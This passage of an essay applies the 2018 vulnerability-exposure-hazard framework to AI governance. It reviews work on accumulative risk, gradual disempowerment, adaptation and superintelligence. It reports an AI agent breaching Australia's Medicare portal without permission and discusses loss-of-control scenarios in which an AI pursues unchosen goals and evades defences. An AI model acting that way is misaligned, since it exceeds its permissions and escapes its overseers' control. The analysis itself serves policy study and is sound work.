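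Governments have changed less than researchers have. Jehn and colleagues found that the literature on global catastrophic and existential risk grew from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. But Sundaram and Mani report that institutions still mostly govern these risks one hazard at a time and address the underlying vulnerabilities much less clearly. The United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 that requires planners to take such risks into account. Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies, close to the list of great hazards that Liu and colleagues considered too narrow.

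### Objections and a rival classification

The hardest objection to answer is that even a global collapse would fall far short of extinction, which ÓhÉigeartaigh considers very difficult to bring about. Cremer and Kemp offer a reply, though not specifically in defence of the 2018 paper. They argue that nobody understands human society and the Earth well enough to separate catastrophes that could end humanity from those that could not, given that economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead. They would instead ask how much an event adds to the overall chance of extinction and by what plausible route. Their argument is a good reason to study smaller shocks, but it doesn't show that those shocks add much to the chance of extinction.

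Liu and colleagues could instead rely on the other half of Bostrom's definition, the permanent loss of potential, but Cremer and Kemp criticize this half. They point out that under it, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Many people would consider that a good outcome. The case for a boring apocalypse therefore depends on contested values, unless its defenders limit the claim to a permanent collapse that almost everyone would regard as terrible.

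Because the framework gives no probabilities, a government can't use it to decide whether to spend its next million on crop diversity or on securing computer chips. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Such figures at least allow comparisons, but Ord describes them as very uncertain, and Sundaram and Mani warn that a speculative number that is too low can lead people to neglect a risk.

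Their example is volcanoes. Ord put the chance that a supervolcano would cause an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, while Cassidy and Mani put the risk this century of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation as high as 1 in 6. To get from one figure to the other, someone would have to estimate how often such an eruption would lead to permanent ruin, which depends on vulnerability and exposure. The framework shows that this estimate is needed but can't supply it. The UN report also suggests that experts can choose priorities without precise probabilities, since it narrowed 302 hazards to ten.

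Another problem is that almost anything can count as a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues list high birth rates, globalised diets and religious belief in the end times. They also include the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might switch off, and suggest that biological ageing might belong on the list too. Sundaram and Mani call it "perhaps controversial" that Bostrom treats ageing as a global catastrophic risk, and the same doubt applies here. Liu and colleagues can reply that they set simulations and ageing apart as ontological vulnerabilities, and that they meant the table to help researchers see how their work fits together. That is a fair defence of the table as a research aid, but it is less help to an official who needs a reason to leave something off the list.

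*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a rival classification by Shahar Avin and colleagues (2018) in the same issue of *Futures*, is stricter about this. It classifies a threat by which critical system it would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. In the asteroid example, as Sundaram and Mani summarise it, people lack the technology to stop the impact, a dust cloud spreads the harm, and the loss of sunlight disrupts food production. Greeting customs would have to fit all three parts, but they would probably explain only a little of the spread. The classification by Liu and colleagues is more useful for deciding who is responsible, while Avin and colleagues' is better for checking whether a weakness could lead to a global disaster at all. It would make sense to check that before assigning blame.

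## What does the argument imply for governing AI?

AI is the first extended example in Liu, Lauta and Maas's 2018 paper. At the time, most research on catastrophic AI risk concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks. Researchers asked whether such a system could arise by repeatedly improving itself, when that might happen, and how to make an AI system's goals match what people intend, which is known as alignment. Liu and colleagues call this work "worthwhile and necessary" but object that it covers only the most direct route from AI to catastrophe.

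### Indirect dangers from AI

AI would not have to be superhuman to contribute to an existential outcome. Liu and colleagues write, in a remark they call cynical, that human-level intelligence already seems more than sufficient. It was enough, for example, for people to build nuclear weapons.

The main example is surveillance. AI that hacks automatically, analyses huge amounts of data and steers drones could help governments catch someone who was engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian regime could use the same tools to identify targets. The tools could also destabilize nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive an attack. One of the paper's sources concerns unmanned craft that hunt submarines. A country that could no longer hide its submarines might decide to fire early. An official who considered only the pandemic risk would approve the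 system and overlook its other effects.

Liu and colleagues also worry about harms that are not existential in themselves, such as job losses, automated cyberattacks and propaganda. These could make the public so anxious and distrustful that governments pass rushed laws at home and cooperate less abroad. Countries would then be worse at dealing with climate change and engineered organisms as well as AI. The paper offers no evidence for any of these steps. Public anxiety might equally push governments to cooperate.

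Liu and colleagues warn that politicians might adopt easy remedies, such as vaccine production and subsidies for technical AI safety research, to avoid harder changes. They still call the safety research "crucial" to address the risk from superintelligence.

The paper's classification handles AI less well. The table of vulnerabilities lists misaligned AI as intended, alongside risky nuclear launch policies. The table of exposures lists AI in general as an indirect exposure of society, along with nuclear power, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Elsewhere the paper describes AI as a technology that poses existential hazards, so AI comes under all three terms of the formula. Hardly any developer wants a misaligned system, so "intended" is a poor label for misalignment. Indirect exposure fits better, because companies build AI for other reasons and the danger is a side effect. The choice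 matters to lawyers, who treat a company that meant to create a danger differently from one that was careless.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* takes up the paper's examples of dangerous narrow AI, or systems built for limited tasks. It looks for indirect ways such systems could lead to catastrophe, without assuming that anyone will build AI with general human-level ability.

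### Lauta's own record on AI

Lauta doesn't appear to have published a view on AI risk apart from his joint work. In spring 2023 the University of Copenhagen, where he is prorector, slightly softened its ban on ChatGPT by letting individual study programmes allow it in exams. University Post's *The future is now* quotes the deputy director for education, Rie Snekkerup, on that decision, but not Lauta. Exam rules wouldn't be evidence of his views on catastrophe in any case.

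Morten Axel Pedersen, rather than Lauta, leads the University of Copenhagen's wider work on AI. He will spend three years bringing AI into research, teaching and administration, according to University Post's *Here is UCPH’s new deputy prorector for AI* (August 2026).

### How smaller harms could add up

Other researchers have since described in more detail how an AI catastrophe could happen slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence seizes the world's resources to pursue its own goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

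Kasirzadeh describes how this could happen. A fault in one AI system spreads to others that rely on its output. The failures amplify each other across the economy, politics and the military, each making the next harder to correct. Past a certain threshold, even a modest shock can bring down the whole system.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Faked media have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, public distrust hampers the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

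In the 2018 paper's terms, the cyberattack is the hazard, the distrust and economic weakness are vulnerabilities, and the connected grids create exposure. But the story doesn't illustrate the claim that a modest shock would be enough to cause a "boring apocalypse", because blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. One objection is that earlier civilisations recovered. Kasirzadeh, like Liu and colleagues, answers that the world has become more closely connected, which explains why harm would spread but not why it would be permanent.

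Kasirzadeh recommends addressing decisive risks through central control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for a banking crisis. She doesn't cite the 2018 paper, though she thanks Maas for feedback.

### How a loss of influence could become permanent

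Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a better explanation of permanence. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. Firms need workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and people can refuse to do these things.

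If AI took over most of this work, people would lose that leverage even if they kept the vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy, would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them.

This account fills a gap in the argument from past collapses. Even brutal regimes needed people, and they eventually failed if they could not meet basic human needs. If AI removed that limit, a bad system could last indefinitely. The 2018 formula also requires a hazard to set off the damage, but this account does not. Each firm and government adopts AI because its competitors do, and the economy may grow throughout.

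Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh but not the 2018 paper. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AI may decide or own, and strengthening democratic processes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the pressure comes from competition between firms and between states.

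Both accounts may underestimate public resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that their feedback loops only ever make matters worse, whereas people who dislike a technology organise against it and sometimes change its course. The objection is fair but somewhat overstated, since both papers consider resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies enriched by AI would shape politics and opinion in their own favour, and that automated policing could make protest ineffective. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. However, neither paper shows that resistance would fail. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict, which is close to the worry about anxious publics and rushed laws in the 2018 paper.

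### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to turning this line of thought into practical measures. It separates efforts to change which AI systems exist and who can use them from efforts to reduce the harm once a given system is in circulation, which it calls adaptation. This resembles the division between mitigation and adaptation in the 2018 paper, but Bernardi and colleagues don't cite that paper. They compare their approach to climate policy, which makes the same distinction.

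Their case for adaptation rests partly on the falling cost of training AI. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people can build a dangerous system, governments will find it harder to control them all.

Adaptation can work at three points, which Bernardi and colleagues illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder, for instance by keeping staff contact details private. *Defence* makes it less likely to succeed, through training and strict limits on who can open sensitive files. *Remedy* reduces the damage afterwards, for instance if the company has planted false documents among the real ones so that a buyer can't trust the stolen files.

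Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to the danger that institutions hand over important decisions to AI. Governments could restrict automation in high-stakes fields, require human approval and audits, and remove AI decision-makers that cause harm. These proposals are more specific than anything in the 2018 paper, but Bernardi and colleagues offer them as illustrations and don't vouch for their merits.

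Measurement remains a problem. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on a tradition of resilience indicators, which researchers choose by tracing how a shock might come about. Such indicators could help a ministry find out whether it had reduced a vulnerability. Using them still requires a judgement about what to preserve, because a society can cope with a shock by protecting its existing institutions or by replacing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists measures in use or under development, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA and plans for responding to cyberattacks, but calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

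### The Medicare breach

A small incident in 2026 shows how the three terms might apply to AI. In June, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" ("Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", Information Age, November 2026). The 2018 paper predates the incident, so the analysis below applies the paper's terms but is not taken from the paper itself.

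The hazard was an agent acting without permission. The portal was exposed because the agent could reach it. The vulnerability included whatever weakness let the agent in and the lack of any arrangement for quickly telling the government what had happened. In the 2018 paper's terms, that missing arrangement would be an institutional vulnerability caused by omission.

Two American state laws, both described in "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), address this last weakness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

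A report mainly reduces institutional vulnerability, by giving officials a chance to limit the damage and fix the weakness before another agent finds it. Bernardi and colleagues therefore count shared incident reports as a remedy. A report can't stop an agent or disconnect a portal, but the duty to report might reduce the hazard a little if developers supervise their agents more closely to avoid having to report on them.

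Either deadline would be far shorter than the wait in Australia, but neither law clearly covers a case like this. New York's duty applies to critical incidents, which may not include a breach with minor effects. A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. And Australian officials wouldn't learn of a report made in California or New York unless somebody passed it on, and ensuring that would take an international arrangement.

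Lauta's older work on blame is also useful here. OpenAI can be asked to justify the delay if it knew about the breach and kept quiet, or to explain its monitoring if it didn't know. This is true even if nobody could have predicted that this agent would enter this portal, just as nobody could have predicted the L'Aquila earthquake.

### Would resilience matter against superintelligence?

The main dispute is whether any of this would help against a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would end up with goals that nobody chose and would kill everyone in pursuing them. On this view, no society is robust enough to survive, even with backup power and well-trained officials. In the formula, vulnerability and exposure would both equal 1 whatever governments did,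 so the risk would equal the chance that somebody builds the system.

Liu and colleagues don't say whether superintelligence is among the few hazards they consider too large for resilience to matter. If it is, their framework is of little use once such a system exists.

Defenders of the argument can reply that institutions affect whether a superintelligence ever exists, since people, unlike with an asteroid, have to decide to build it. Governments that distrust each other are more likely to race, and the 2018 paper mentions research suggesting that an arms race could lead someone to deploy a powerful AI system before testing it properly. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would require states that can agree on a halt and enforce it.

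This reply is convincing, but it changes the framework, which treats hazard and vulnerability as separate terms. With AI, the same weak institutions can make the hazard more likely and leave society less able to cope with it. The reply also supports only part of the original programme. It is a reason to improve treaties, inspections and oversight of developers, but not evidence that food reserves or stronger grids would protect people from a superintelligence.

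How much those other defences help depends on how AI fails. If dangerous systems arrive in a series, each somewhat more capable than the last, society can learn from early incidents, and defences that stop the weaker systems are valuable. If control first fails with a system far beyond human ability, there may be no earlier incidents to learn from. Kasirzadeh notes that even a decisive catastrophe would spread through the infrastructure the AI was connected to, so cutting connections might slow it. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect such a system to find a route that nobody had thought to close.

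*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes loss of control in two parts that resemble vulnerability and hazard. Society first enters a "state of vulnerability", and a catalyst then turns that state into an actual loss of control. According to the playbook, a vulnerable society is highly unlikely to avoid a catalyst forever. That is a good reason to avoid such a state or leave it quickly, but it doesn't show whether a better-prepared society could withstand a superintelligence.

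### How much time is there to adapt?

Recent forecasts make slow reforms look less adequate. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

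Measurements of current systems also show rapid change. METR, an independent evaluator, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. News of the Medicare breach took about as long as one doubling to reach the Australian government.

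Bernardi and colleagues already warned in 2024 that AI might create problems faster than institutions can solve them. They point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Many of the vulnerabilities in the 2018 paper, such as public distrust and perverse incentives, would probably take at least as long to repair. If the forecasts are even roughly right, governments can't rely on adaptation alone.

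They could start with measures that need no deep social change, such as reporting duties, limits on what agents can reach, and human approval for dangerous actions. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend using the most advanced AI for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before widely available systems can exploit them. This could speed up some kinds of adaptation, though it would do more to secure software than to reduce distrust between governments.

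Slowing the hazard would give the longer reforms more time. Bernardi and colleagues want developers to release advanced systems in stages so that society can prepare for each one. Staged release would not help if the danger arose inside the developer's laboratory before release. Governments would then have to restrict development itself.
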